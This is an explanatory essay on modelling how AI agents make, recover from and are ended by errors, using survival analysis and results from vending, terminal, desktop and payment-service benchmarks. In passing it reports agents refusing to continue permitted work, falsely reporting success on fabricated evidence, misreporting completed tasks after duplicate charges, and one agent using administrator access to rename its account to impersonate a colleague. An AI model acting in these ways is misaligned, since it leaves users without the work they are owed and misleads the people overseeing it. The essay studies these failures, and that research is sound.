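# Recoverable and terminal failures of AI agents: recurrent-event, multistate and competing-risks models

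## Why a first error does not settle how an agent's run ends

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by acting, reading the result and acting again, often for hundreds or thousands of turns with no human in between. Agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, while others turn out not to matter and some end the run. Illnesses can follow a similar course, with a patient relapsing and improving several times before the illness ends one way or the other. Statisticians have developed methods for such histories from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. The simplest of these methods follow each subject only to its first failure, which is often too early to stop for an AI agent because the run may still succeed.

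### Two runs of a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave each of nine language models $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to find wholesalers, order goods by email, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. A sub-agent, standing in for a human or a robot, stocked the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A run ended early if the agent could not pay the fee for ten days in a row.

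Most of the failed runs began with the same small mistake. A supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods were in storage that morning, although they might arrive later in the day. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error. Backlund and Petersson remark that a human would have waited for the delivery notice or checked again in the afternoon. The agents responded to the error in very different ways.

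In a run with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agent wrongly announced at message 245 that its business had failed and that it could no longer continue. It did nothing useful for more than 700 messages, and by message 970 it was answering the automatic reminders to carry on with pleas for something to do, including cat videos. Around message 1,002 it began to write about itself in the third person, and while doing so it checked its inbox. At message 1,081 it noticed that a shipping email was dated later than its attempt to stock the machine. The goods had arrived, and the agent recovered by having the sub-agent fill the machine, after which it made some sales.

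The trouble in the shortest run with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also started with a delivery that had not yet arrived. The agent then made its own error by treating ten days without sales as the end of the simulation, which only ten days of unpaid fees would cause. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts. It announced at message 245 that the business was closing, and at message 359 it reported a financial crime to the FBI because the daily fee was still leaving its account. At message 391 it refused to go on, and it did nothing useful after that before the run ended with an empty reply at message 1,076. The simulation had not closed the business, and by the agent's own count it still had $476, enough for 238 more days of fees. The refusal was the terminal failure because the run never left that failed state. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still the best model in the study on average,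 with a mean net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task.

The Gemini agent found the date on the email at message 1,081. If someone had stopped its run at message 1,076, where the Sonnet run ended, a reader of the two logs would have counted two terminal failures. Whether a failure counts as terminal therefore depends partly on how long anyone observes the run. Backlund and Petersson write that derailed runs "rarely recover", but they give examples rather than a count.

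These results are out of date, and Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, now lists the original version as deprecated. Its *Vending-Bench 2* runs for a full simulated year, with suppliers who may cheat or go out of business, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The only score is the bank balance at the end. In an offshoot called the Arena, several agents compete at one location. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from mid-November, gives final balances of $16,484 for Gemini 4 Carbon, $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra and $9,628 for Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth. The best models use tools at a steady rate all year, and Andon Labs sees no sign of the decline that ruined the 2025 runs.

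The strongest agents still err often, but an error now tends to lose them money rather than put them out of business, as it once did. Fable 5.2 placed orders too small for wholesale prices, paid about 40% more than other models for the same goods and had trouble remembering things. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes three models that each averaged more than $9,000, yet it notes that models "misremember prices all the time".

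### Hazard, survival and censoring

A run is one continuous execution of an agent on a task or in a role. A step is one turn of the run, made up of the agent's reasoning, its action and the result it observes. (Vending-Bench counts messages instead, with about two per step.) An error is a deviation in the agent's beliefs, its plan or its environment that may lead to failure. A failure is a breach of what the task requires. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) takes the same distinction from the engineering of dependable computers, where a fault is the possible cause, an error is the deviation in the system's state and a failure is the violation of its specification. A malformed tool call that the agent corrects is therefore an error but not a failure.

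Three more terms come from survival analysis. The hazard is the probability that an event happens at the next step, given that the run is still at risk of it. The survival curve shows the share of runs that get past each step without the event. Censoring means that observation ends before the event occurs. For example, if an agent reaches its step limit without failing, nobody knows how much longer it would have lasted.

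In symbols, let T be the step at which the event happens. Then the hazard h and the survival curve S are

h(t) = P(T = t, given T ≥ t)

S(t) = P(T > t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]

The terms are multiplied because a run can survive to step t only by surviving every step before it. If C is the last step observed, the log records the smaller of T and C, and which of the two it is.

An example with ten runs shows what the mark is for. One run fails at step 3, an operator stops two after step 5, and another fails at step 8. Ten runs were at risk at step 3, so the estimated hazard there is 1/10. Only seven were left at step 8, so the estimate there is 1/7. The estimated probability of surviving past step 8 is therefore 0.9 × 6/7, or 77%. An analyst who excluded the two stopped runs would get 75%, and one who counted them as survivors would get 80%. Multiplying together one minus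 each estimated hazard in this way gives the Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard estimate of S. This method assumes that the operator's reason for stopping a run had nothing to do with how the run was going. That assumption is doubtful for AI agents, since people tend to stop runs that are going badly.

The method already has users in the field. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to an experiment in which an agent could, at any of 20 steps, make a "claim" that ended its episode. The study treats agents that never claimed as censored at step 20, draws Kaplan–Meier curves and fits the hazard with a logistic regression:

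log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + Xβ

Here α(t) is a baseline for each step, X describes the conditions under which the agent worked, and β measures how much each condition changes the log-odds of a claim. Analyzing only the first claim loses no information in this experiment, because a claim ends the episode. An error such as misreading a delivery date does not by itself end a run, so the agent can still correct it or make further errors.

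Hazard estimates also depend on whether time is measured in messages or simulated days. The Sonnet run that ended in refusal covered 1,076 messages but only about 18 simulated days, whereas messages from o3-mini, an OpenAI model, spanned as many as 222 days. A hazard per message and a hazard per day would rank such runs quite differently.

### If every step must be right

In the simplest model of a long run, the run succeeds only if every step is right. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, a run of N steps succeeds with probability p^N. The hazard is 1 − p at every step, so the survival curve falls by that proportion each time.

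At p = 0.99, the chance of success falls below 50% at 69 steps and is 13% at 200. A Vending-Bench run of 2,000 messages has roughly 1,000 steps, so its chance of success would be about 0.004%. At p = 0.999, the chance of success doesn't fall below 50% until 693 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows runs about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

A model in which an error rules out later success is right for some work. If an agent mistakenly sends a payment that nobody can recall, the first error does settle the outcome. But the model doesn't fit the Gemini agent's run, in which the agent made an error, remained in that error for 836 messages and then sold goods. It also doesn't fit the agents in Vending-Bench 2, which constantly make small mistakes over prices.

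The formula p^N is sound if p is the probability that a step either contains no error or has its errors repaired later. But p then depends on what the agent does after the step, so tests of single actions cannot measure it. The length of a run, N, also depends partly on the agent's errors. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. An analyst who puts the observed N into p^N as though the task had fixed it will therefore misjudge the agent.

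### Ord's half-life

The best-known survival model of AI agents is a continuous version of the same idea. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, began from data on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, which the research organisation METR had assembled. METR sums up an agent by its time horizon, the length of task, in time a human would need, that the agent completes half the time. Ord asked what would explain the way success falls off as tasks get longer, and proposed a constant hazard: for every minute of human work that a task contains, the agent runs the same risk of failing. Success then declines exponentially,

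S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

where t is the length of the task in human minutes and H is the agent's half-life, which on this model is the same thing as its 50% time horizon.

His rationale is that a task takes the agent through a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and that a longer task has more of them. To succeed at the whole, the agent must succeed at every subtask. It does not matter how finely one cuts the task up. An hour's work may count as one piece or as six pieces of ten minutes, and the chance of getting through it is the same. Several predictions follow:

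- Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has one chance in four of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.
- The task length for any other success rate q is H × ln(q)/ln(0.5). That is about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%.
- The process has no memory. An agent that has come through fifty minutes is neither safer nor in more danger in the next minute than one that has just begun.

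METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. The ratio between them is 0.25, compared with 0.32 under Ord's model, which Ord judged close enough given the noise. Across the six agents he plotted, his curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one free parameter instead of two.

He took this fit as evidence that current agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes", because if success requires every subtask to succeed, agents are evidently not making up for the ones they get wrong. Humans succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. Under a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. He suggested that humans may be better at correcting subtasks that went wrong, or that the curve may fall more slowly because it pools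 people of different ability, since a mixture of exponential curves falls more slowly than any single exponential does. He called the analysis merely suggestive and did not claim that it held beyond METR's tasks.

A constant hazard is weak evidence that an agent recovers poorly from its errors. We should expect a constant rate of failure whenever the rates of error and repair are both constant, however high the repair rate is. For example, an agent that makes an error at one step in 400 and never repairs any will fail for good at the same rate as an agent that makes an error at one step in 20 and immediately repairs 19 out of every 20. Both have a half-life of about 277 steps, and their survival curves are identical. Supervising them would still be very different, because only the second agent can repair its errors.

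In any case the constant hazard has not lasted. Hamilton (2026) found it implausible from the start, since in most fields risk changes with time: people are far more likely to die in infancy than in the years after it. He fitted a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the scale and κ the shape. At κ = 1 the hazard is constant, and below 1 it falls as the task goes on. His estimates were near 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models. At κ = 0.6 an agent succeeds at 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, where the half-life model would give it 25%. For tasks half as long as the horizon the correction goes the other way, to 63% from 71%. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result and withdrew his hypothesis.

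The falling hazard does not show that agents recover from errors, just as the constant one did not justify Ord's inference that they don't. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the METR data cannot distinguish a hazard that falls within each task from differences in difficulty between tasks, because they compare success on different tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a constant hazard of 1% per minute and the other half a constant hazard of 10%. The average starts at 5.5%. After 30 minutes the agent has failed at nearly all of the hard tasks, so most of the remaining attempts are at easy ones and the average has dropped to about 1.6%, though no task has become any safer. The paper proposes running the same agent on the same task many times, which would establish the shape of the hazard. Learning about recovery also requires examining what happens during each run.

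### What a first-failure analysis discards

The two vending machine runs can also be written as rows of data, with message numbers taken from the traces that Backlund and Petersson printed.

| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shortest run |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of the error | message 245 | message 190 |
| Later errors | none described | misread closing rule, false closure, report to the FBI |
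| From first sign to recovery or end | 836 messages | 886 messages |
| Recovery | message 1,081 | none |
| Ending | message limit, after some sales | refusal, then an empty reply at message 1,076 |

An analyst who takes the first error as the event keeps only the top row, in which the runs are nearly the same. Taking terminal failure as the event captures the endings better, because the Sonnet run then has a failure and the Gemini run is censored at the message limit. But the Gemini run then looks as if nothing went wrong in it. Both analyses leave out the 836 messages.

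The time after a first error matters because the agent keeps acting. One run with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then wrote to the supplier every day, threatening legal action first at 30 days' notice and eventually at one second's, while the daily fee used up its money. The first error was trivial, and nearly all the harm came from the time the agent spent in error. An earlier error can also make a later one harmful. The Sonnet agent's mistake about the closing rule would have been harmless if it had not already been failing to stock its machine.

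Researchers need a record of recoveries to measure how often and how quickly agents repair their errors. They also need it to find the point of lock-in, the step in a failed run after which no successful recovery is observed. Final scores don't provide this information, and *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, notes that terminal outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

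The remaining loss is the kind of ending, which perhaps bears most directly on repairs. The worst o3-mini run began typing out its tool calls as ordinary text and could not make a real one for about 1,300 messages. A format check might have saved that run but would not have helped the Sonnet agent, which had decided that its business was dead. Backlund and Petersson also set the daily fee to zero for GPT-4o mini, so that the fee could no longer bankrupt it. Sales did not rise. With that ending removed, the agent had more opportunity to fail in another way, and it fell into loops of waiting for the next day.

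Three kinds of model use information that the first failure alone does not provide. Recurrent-event models count every error in a run and estimate how many an agent will have made by a given step. Multistate models treat a run as movement between states such as working, erring and failed, with a rate for each move, so they account for recoveries and time spent in error. Competing-risks models distinguish the ways a run can end and estimate the probability of each by a given step, taking the other possible endings into account.

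## When an error becomes unrecoverable

Anyone who models how runs end must first decide which failures are terminal. A failure may be called terminal in at least three situations. The environment may make recovery impossible, the agent may fail to recover although it could, or the run may use up its budget while still in error.

### Three senses of "terminal"

No agent can recover once Vending-Bench has closed its business over unpaid fees, or once it has made a payment that nobody can reverse. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that refused to go on still had an open business. A better agent could have continued, and perhaps the same agent could have too after a message from an operator. Recovery also depends on the message budget. The Gemini 2.0 Flash run would have ended while still in error if its limit had been 1,000 messages instead of 2,000.

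In symbols, let

R(x, a, b, u)

be the probability that a run recovers from state x when agent a has b steps left and help u is available. If the environment allows no return, R is zero for every agent, every budget and every kind of help. At the step limit b is zero, so R is zero too, but a larger budget might raise it. A run in which the agent merely failed to return tells us much less. An agent that escapes from a certain state three times in ten will leave seven runs in ten looking terminal. Restarting it many times from a saved copy of that state would show whether R is low, though not that it is zero. If ten restarts all fail, R could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence), and after thirty failures it could be nearly 10%.

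*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) shows how much the agent, its budget and the help it gets can each change the outcome. In the paper's benchmark, LIMBO, agents work with simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. Some requests time out, and the agent has to work out whether the request took effect before sending it again. If it guesses wrong, it may charge a customer twice.

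When a charge went through but the reply was lost, the risk of a duplicate depended heavily on the model. Six frontier models duplicated the request in 0.5% of runs, and two weaker models did so in 18%. When the request itself was delayed, by 40 seconds to two hours, waiting longer before checking helped. A wrapper that waited five minutes avoided duplicates in 67% of runs, and one that waited an hour avoided them in 84%.

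Help also matters, provided that the agent asks for it. Agents in LIMBO could consult a simulated operator who knew what had happened. When a service offered no way to look up a past request, frontier agents consulted the operator in 87% of the runs in which a faulty request had taken effect, and they duplicated 13% of the requests. When they could look up the request themselves, they usually did so instead of consulting the operator, and the duplicate rate was at least 28% for requests that were unsafe to repeat.

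### Lock-in in 1,184 failed coding runs

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of how agents get stuck. It covers runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal, with automatic tests of the final result. Seven models each worked under three scaffolds, the programs that pass a model's commands to the terminal and return the output. Of 5,040 possible runs, 3,843 finished normally. To compare all 21 combinations of model and scaffold on the same tasks, Zhao and colleagues kept only the 89 tasks that every combination had covered. They lost 75 of those runs to execution failures, which left 610 runs that succeeded at the task and 1,184 that failed, a total of 1,794.

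The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pass rates ranged from 19% to 45%, so the exact step counts probably don't apply to agents in late 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then read each failed run and decided the final labels. They agreed closely about timing, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement), but both apparently worked from the same draft, which would tend to make them agree.

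For each failed run the annotators marked three steps:

- The decisive error is the one that determined the eventual failure, which need not be the first error in the run. Its median position was step 7.
- Lock-in is the point after which the annotators saw no correct recovery. The median was about step 12.
- The first visible sign is the earliest output that reveals the failure. The median was about step 16.

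The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through, and the agent kept working long after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues call an error after lock-in "empirically unrecoverable" because they did not see the agent recover. They do not claim that recovery was impossible.

They define the recovery window as the number of steps from the decisive error to lock-in. Its median is one step, which looks like a mistake, since 12 − 7 = 5. But the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between the medians, as three invented runs show:

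| | Decisive error | Lock-in | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Run B | 7 | 20 | 13 |
| Run C | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

The median decisive error comes from run B, the median lock-in from run C and the median window from run A, so the median window need not equal the difference between the other two medians. Means do subtract, and here the mean window of 4.7 steps is the mean lock-in of 11.7 minus the mean decisive error of 7. The real windows were also skewed. In 39% of failed runs the decisive error and lock-in fell on the same step, while in 239 runs, or 20%, the window lasted more than ten steps. The gap of about ten steps that Zhao and colleagues report between the decisive error and the first visible sign is also a difference between medians, and the median for the sign covers only the runs that showed one.

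### A directory change that failed silently

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. At step 2 it entered a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, as a successful change of directory would, so the agent assumed that it had moved, but it was still in its starting folder. The search probably found no repository, in which case the command stays in the current folder without reporting an error. Zhao and colleagues mark step 2 as the decisive error.

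Lock-in is dated to step 6, when the agent set up a branch and began building the site. The agent then wrote every page in the wrong folder without meeting an error. At step 23 it tried to add its work to the repository, and Git returned an error because there was no repository. The window for recovery had lasted four steps, and the failure stayed hidden for 17 steps after lock-in.

The environment still allowed the agent to recover after step 6. The agent could have printed the name of its current folder at any time, and even at step 23 it could have moved the finished pages, which were ordinary files. One sentence of advice would probably have saved the run. Lock-in at step 6 means only that this agent didn't correct the error in this run.

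It is also unclear when the failure first became visible. Zhao and colleagues show no output from the two Git commands at step 6, although Git normally prints an error when someone runs them outside a repository, as it did at step 23. If Git printed an error at step 6 and the agent or the scaffold missed it, the failure was visible from the moment of lock-in.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a second model could have caught such failures in time. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of a run and asked whether the run had already locked in, using 2,659 openings from 600 runs, half of which eventually failed. The model's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it missed most lock-ins. It caught 18.2% of them when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's requirements. The requirements helped most where the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share caught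 from 3% to 22%. Failures caused by the environment show in the agent's behavior anyway, and the share of those caught rose only from 38% to 42%.

The monitor flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in, so it mostly detected failures that were already unrecoverable. The 82% figure also depends on the share of runs that fail. The monitor raised false alarms on 2–3% of the openings of successful runs, and if failures were rare, these would make up a much larger share of all alarms.

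### What agents did before and after lock-in

Only 18% of failed runs stopped soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted all of them by what the agent mainly did in the remaining steps:

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
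| Runs checks that cannot change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success on fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents used the most steps when they tried to repair the wrong problem. They knew something had failed but misdiagnosed the cause and kept trying plausible fixes for it, so telling them that they had failed would not have helped much.

Fabricated success appeared in 26% of failed runs, including runs where it was not the main activity. In 84% of these cases it began at or after lock-in, but this timing doesn't establish Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that fabrication is a response to unrecoverable failure rather than a cause of it. Lock-in is the point at which the agent stops making progress towards a correction, and an agent that decides to fake a result stops because of that decision. It is therefore unsurprising that the median fabrication began exactly at lock-in.

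Errors were also common in successful runs, 71% of which recovered from at least one. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that agents should cap their repair efforts at around the length of a typical success. That seems too strict, because half of the successful recoveries took five steps or more, and a cap at five would have cut many of them off. Failed recoveries have no natural end, so their median of 12 steps partly reflects when the agent or the scaffold stopped. Setting a sensible cap would require knowing how likely an agent is to recover at the next step after five, ten or twenty steps in error.

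Visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But the agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Agents that read their error messages presumably recover more often. However, part of the gap arises because failed runs often reach lock-in quickly, which leaves the agent less time to respond.

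### Why lock-in times do not give a hazard

Zhao and colleagues marked lock-in only in failed runs, so their data cannot support an estimate of the hazard of terminal failure with lock-in as the terminal event. The runs at risk at each step should include those that will later succeed. Every failed run locks in sooner or later, so a survival curve drawn from failed runs alone falls to zero however good the agent is. About half of the 1,184 failed runs had locked in by step 12, which is about 33% of all 1,794 runs.

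The main problem is that the label depends on the future, and adding the successful runs to the denominator does not solve it. Suppose two agents are building a site in the wrong folder at step 12. One prints its current folder at step 15, moves its files and succeeds, while the other never checks. The annotator will mark lock-in at step 12 in the second run and nothing in the first, although the two runs were identical at that step. A hazard can depend only on what has happened so far, and here the history up to step 12 doesn't determine whether lock-in has occurred.

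Hindsight also affects the recovery window, because errors that agents repaired have no lock-in and so no window. The one-step median therefore describes only unrepaired errors, and doesn't measure how long an agent usually has to correct a mistake. It also doesn't show how long outside help would still work, as the finished web pages at step 23 illustrate. The definitions are also strained, because a decisive error is supposed to determine a run's failure, yet Zhao and colleagues describe successful runs as recovering from decisive errors.

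Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that timed out or ended abnormally, and they acknowledge that this could bias the results. A run that times out during a long repair is censored and should be counted as at risk until it stops. Excluding such runs removes some of the longest repair attempts from the data.

In a better design, researchers would choose starting points by a rule that uses only the past, such as "the agent has been in the wrong folder for ten steps". They could then follow every run that meets the rule until it ends, or restart agents from states saved when the rule was met. They could estimate R directly either way, and with restarts they could also vary the agent, its budget and the help it receives.

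### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide up a task, to see whether each run contained anything that could have stopped the failure. A fresh instance of Anthropic's Claude, an LLM, annotated each run and recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The researchers give no figure for Claude's agreement with human annotators. The closest check is a comparison with the decisive steps that people had marked in 88 of the same runs. The fault Claude recorded was within one step of the human-marked step in 59% of cases.

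In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. In 41 of these, an agent could see the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs, and there was some response, usually a retry or a new plan, in 34.

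None of these responses removed the error completely, and only four removed part of it. Typically a new plan changed the agent's next action but kept the false belief behind the old one, so the same loop came back in another form. The zero cannot serve as a recovery rate, because it follows almost directly from how the study chose its errors. If a response had fully removed an error, the consequences would not normally have reached the end of the run, and the annotator would have recorded a different error. Indeed, in 11 runs Claude placed the origin later than the human label, mostly because the agents had repaired the error that people had marked and then failed through another one. The 72% is more informative, but without successful runs for comparison we can't tell whether unused evidence distinguishes failed runs from successful ones.

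Claude also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so a restored agent would have repeated it. These judgments are based on reading the runs, and nobody restored the agents and let them try again. The conditions were also easy, because in 92 runs no agent had changed anything in a shared or outside system.

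Wang and colleagues describe such a change in a run from another collection. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would have ended the wait, but the account would still have had the wrong name.

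### What rollback restores

A rollback returns an agent to a saved checkpoint, which can include its conversation, its notes and the files in its workspace. It cannot unsend an email or take back a payment. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) left checkpoint-and-restore out of its main comparison because an agent's operator cannot take a snapshot of a remote cloud or payment service. The paper tested what agents do instead when such a service fails mid-task.

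They ran each task twice from the same random seed, once undisturbed and once with a fault, so that an agent too weak for the task would not count as one that recovers badly. If C is 1 when the undisturbed run of a pair succeeds and F is 1 when the faulty run succeeds, then

conditional recovery rate = (sum of C × F) / (sum of C)

In the main study, the service made the requested change but its acknowledgement never arrived. Two small open-weight models succeeded in 83.5% of undisturbed runs, and their conditional recovery rate was 46.7%. The uncertainty is wide because the study used only twelve tasks, and repeating them does not make up for the small number.

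A later test with Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 moved the fault to different points in the change. These are the conditional recovery rates on the four tasks that allowed all three timings:

| When the fault strikes | Automatic retry | Check first, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the acknowledgement | 43% | 75% |

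Before the change there is nothing to undo, so a retry is safe. For failures partway through, the 26% comes entirely from one cloud task, where checking first worked every time, while it never worked in the other three tasks. In a Git task, for example, an interrupted operation had left behind a lock file that the recovery program could not remove. An engineer could have deleted the file in seconds, so recovery was possible in that environment, even though the agents never managed it. Sah and colleagues built the retries into the software around the model, and that software partly accounts for the low rates.

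Li found a harder limit, which no amount of reasoning can overcome. Suppose that a request times out and a check shows no sign of it. The request may have been lost, in which case the agent can finish the task only by sending it again, or it may be delayed and take effect later. Until it takes effect, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always resends a lost request within T seconds will therefore also resend a delayed one whenever the delay is longer than T plus the time the service takes to show new records. Frontier models duplicated 56% of such delayed requests, but almost never duplicated a request when only the reply was lost.

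An idempotency key removes the dilemma. The agent attaches this label to a request, and the service carries out requests with the same label at most once, so resending is harmless. When Li made keys available for every request that was unsafe to repeat, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the runs with delayed requests, agents resent a request with its original key 432 times and never caused a duplicate. On two occasions an agent made up a new key for the retry, and both times the action was carried out twice.

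Rollback makes this problem worse if it erases the agent's memory of what it has already sent. Wang and colleagues cite a security study in which rolling back an agent led to a double payment. AgentRewind, a system by Zhuang and colleagues (2026), tries to avoid this. As Li describes it, the system rewinds the agent's context and workspace but treats calls to outside services as irreversible and replays their results from its log. The agent thus gets the recorded result of a payment without paying again. Wang and colleagues add that the agent resumes with information about its earlier attempt, which might help it avoid repeating a bad plan. They also point out that restoring agents has a general weakness, because a language model writes each request afresh and the service may treat a slightly different version as a new request.

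Whether a duplicate payment counts as a terminal failure depends on what the task requires. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, because the customer was still charged twice. In one set of faulty runs, Claude Opus 5.5 completed the task every time but avoided duplicates in only 77%. The other 23% succeeded if the task only required the invoice to be paid, but failed permanently at the second charge if it required the customer to pay exactly once. In LIMBO's main experiment, agents reported the task as completed at the end of 90% of runs with a duplicate, so their reports would seldom have revealed the error.

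## How often and how quickly agents recover

Zhao and colleagues dated lock-in only in failed runs, so their records can't show what share of errors agents repair. Estimating that share requires a list of the errors in both successful and failed runs, with the outcome of each error. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, compiled such a list from 1,259 runs. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,403 errors, and the agents recovered from 725 (52%) without outside help.

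### What became of 1,403 errors

Most of the runs (986) come from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as editing spreadsheets and moving information between applications. The agents in these runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5, and they worked by looking at the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard. In the other 273 runs, GPT-5 carried out tasks on websites.

For each error, Duan and colleagues recorded up to three steps. Onset is the first step at which the error appears. Recognition is the first step at which the agent acknowledges the error or does something clearly meant to correct it. Recovery is the first step at which the observed state meets a criterion written for that error. The agent can meet this criterion by undoing the error or finding another valid route. In one run, an agent looking for a flight on Delta's website clicked the browser's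 address bar instead of the departure field (step 3) and typed "SEA" there. It recognized the error at step 5 and reopened Delta's site at step 8, so this recovery took five steps.

Agents can also recover without noticing an error. For example, an agent may keep switching between two product pages after it has learned that only one product fits the budget, and then choose that product, ending the loop without ever mentioning it. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the annotators found no separate point at which the agent recognized the error.

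| Model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Recovered | Share recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OSWorld | 304 | 588 | 268 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld | 339 | 343 | 226 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | OSWorld | 343 | 271 | 165 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 66 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Across the three OSWorld models, the share recovered was 54.8%. The lower share on Web tasks is hard to interpret because the model, the software around it and the tasks all differed. The Web records also lack screenshots, so the annotators could confirm recoveries only from text feedback and may have missed some.

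The difference between the two Claude models is better supported. On tasks where all three models tested on OSWorld made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8% of its errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4% and Kimi K2.5 from 52.7%. A higher recovery share doesn't necessarily make an agent more reliable. Kimi K2.5 recovered from a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer unrepaired per run because it made fewer errors.

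The shares also depend on how the annotators counted errors. They counted an error that returned after a recovery as a new error, but several failed attempts at one repair as a single error. If an agent corrects the same setting three times and the setting reverts each time, the agent has recovered from three of four errors, or 75%, but still ends the run in error.

Two language models, GPT-6.1-sol and GLM-5.3-Flash, drafted the labels independently, and three researchers checked every one. The researchers could see the models' labels while checking, and the paper gives no rate of agreement among them.

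### Errors that outlast the run

ReInBench labels an error "not recovered" if it was still there when the run ended, whatever ended the run. An agent that declares its task finished will never go back to the error, but if a step limit interrupts a repair, the error is censored.

Errors that start or surface late leave the agent little time to respond. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 619 failed runs of computer-use agents to their causes. In 602 of them, the error became evident before the record ended, typically 17 steps after it was made. In 361 of those 602 runs, the evidence first appeared at the last step.

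The durations in ReInBench have a related problem because they include only errors from which the agents recovered. A repair that needs forty steps enters the data only if the run lasts that long, so short repairs are overrepresented. Among these recoveries, the median was two steps on OSWorld tasks, with a maximum of 78, and three steps on Web tasks, with a maximum of 48. Agents usually noticed an error within about a step, and the time they then needed to correct it varied more.

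A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that at each step the agent removes the error with probability r, and the run ends with the error in place with probability c. Then

share recovered = r / (r + c)

P(recovery takes k steps, given that it happens) = (r + c) × (1 − r − c)^(k−1)

The distribution of observed recovery times depends only on the sum of r and c. An agent with r = 0.09 and c = 0.01 recovers from 90% of its errors, while one with r = 0.01 and c = 0.09 recovers from 10%, yet the median observed recovery takes seven steps for both. If their runs never ended, the medians would be 8 and 69 steps. Duan and colleagues report a median of two steps for each of the three OSWorld models and take this to mean that the models typically recover at a similar speed. Equal medians don't establish this, since the two agents above also have equal medians. A mean calculated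 from observed recovery times would also be too short, because some runs end before a slow recovery can happen.

One remedy is to keep the unrecovered cases in the denominator. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) does this for agents that search for information, with a measure called the Evidence Recovery Function:

ERF(t) = (runs that have recovered by turn t) / (all runs)

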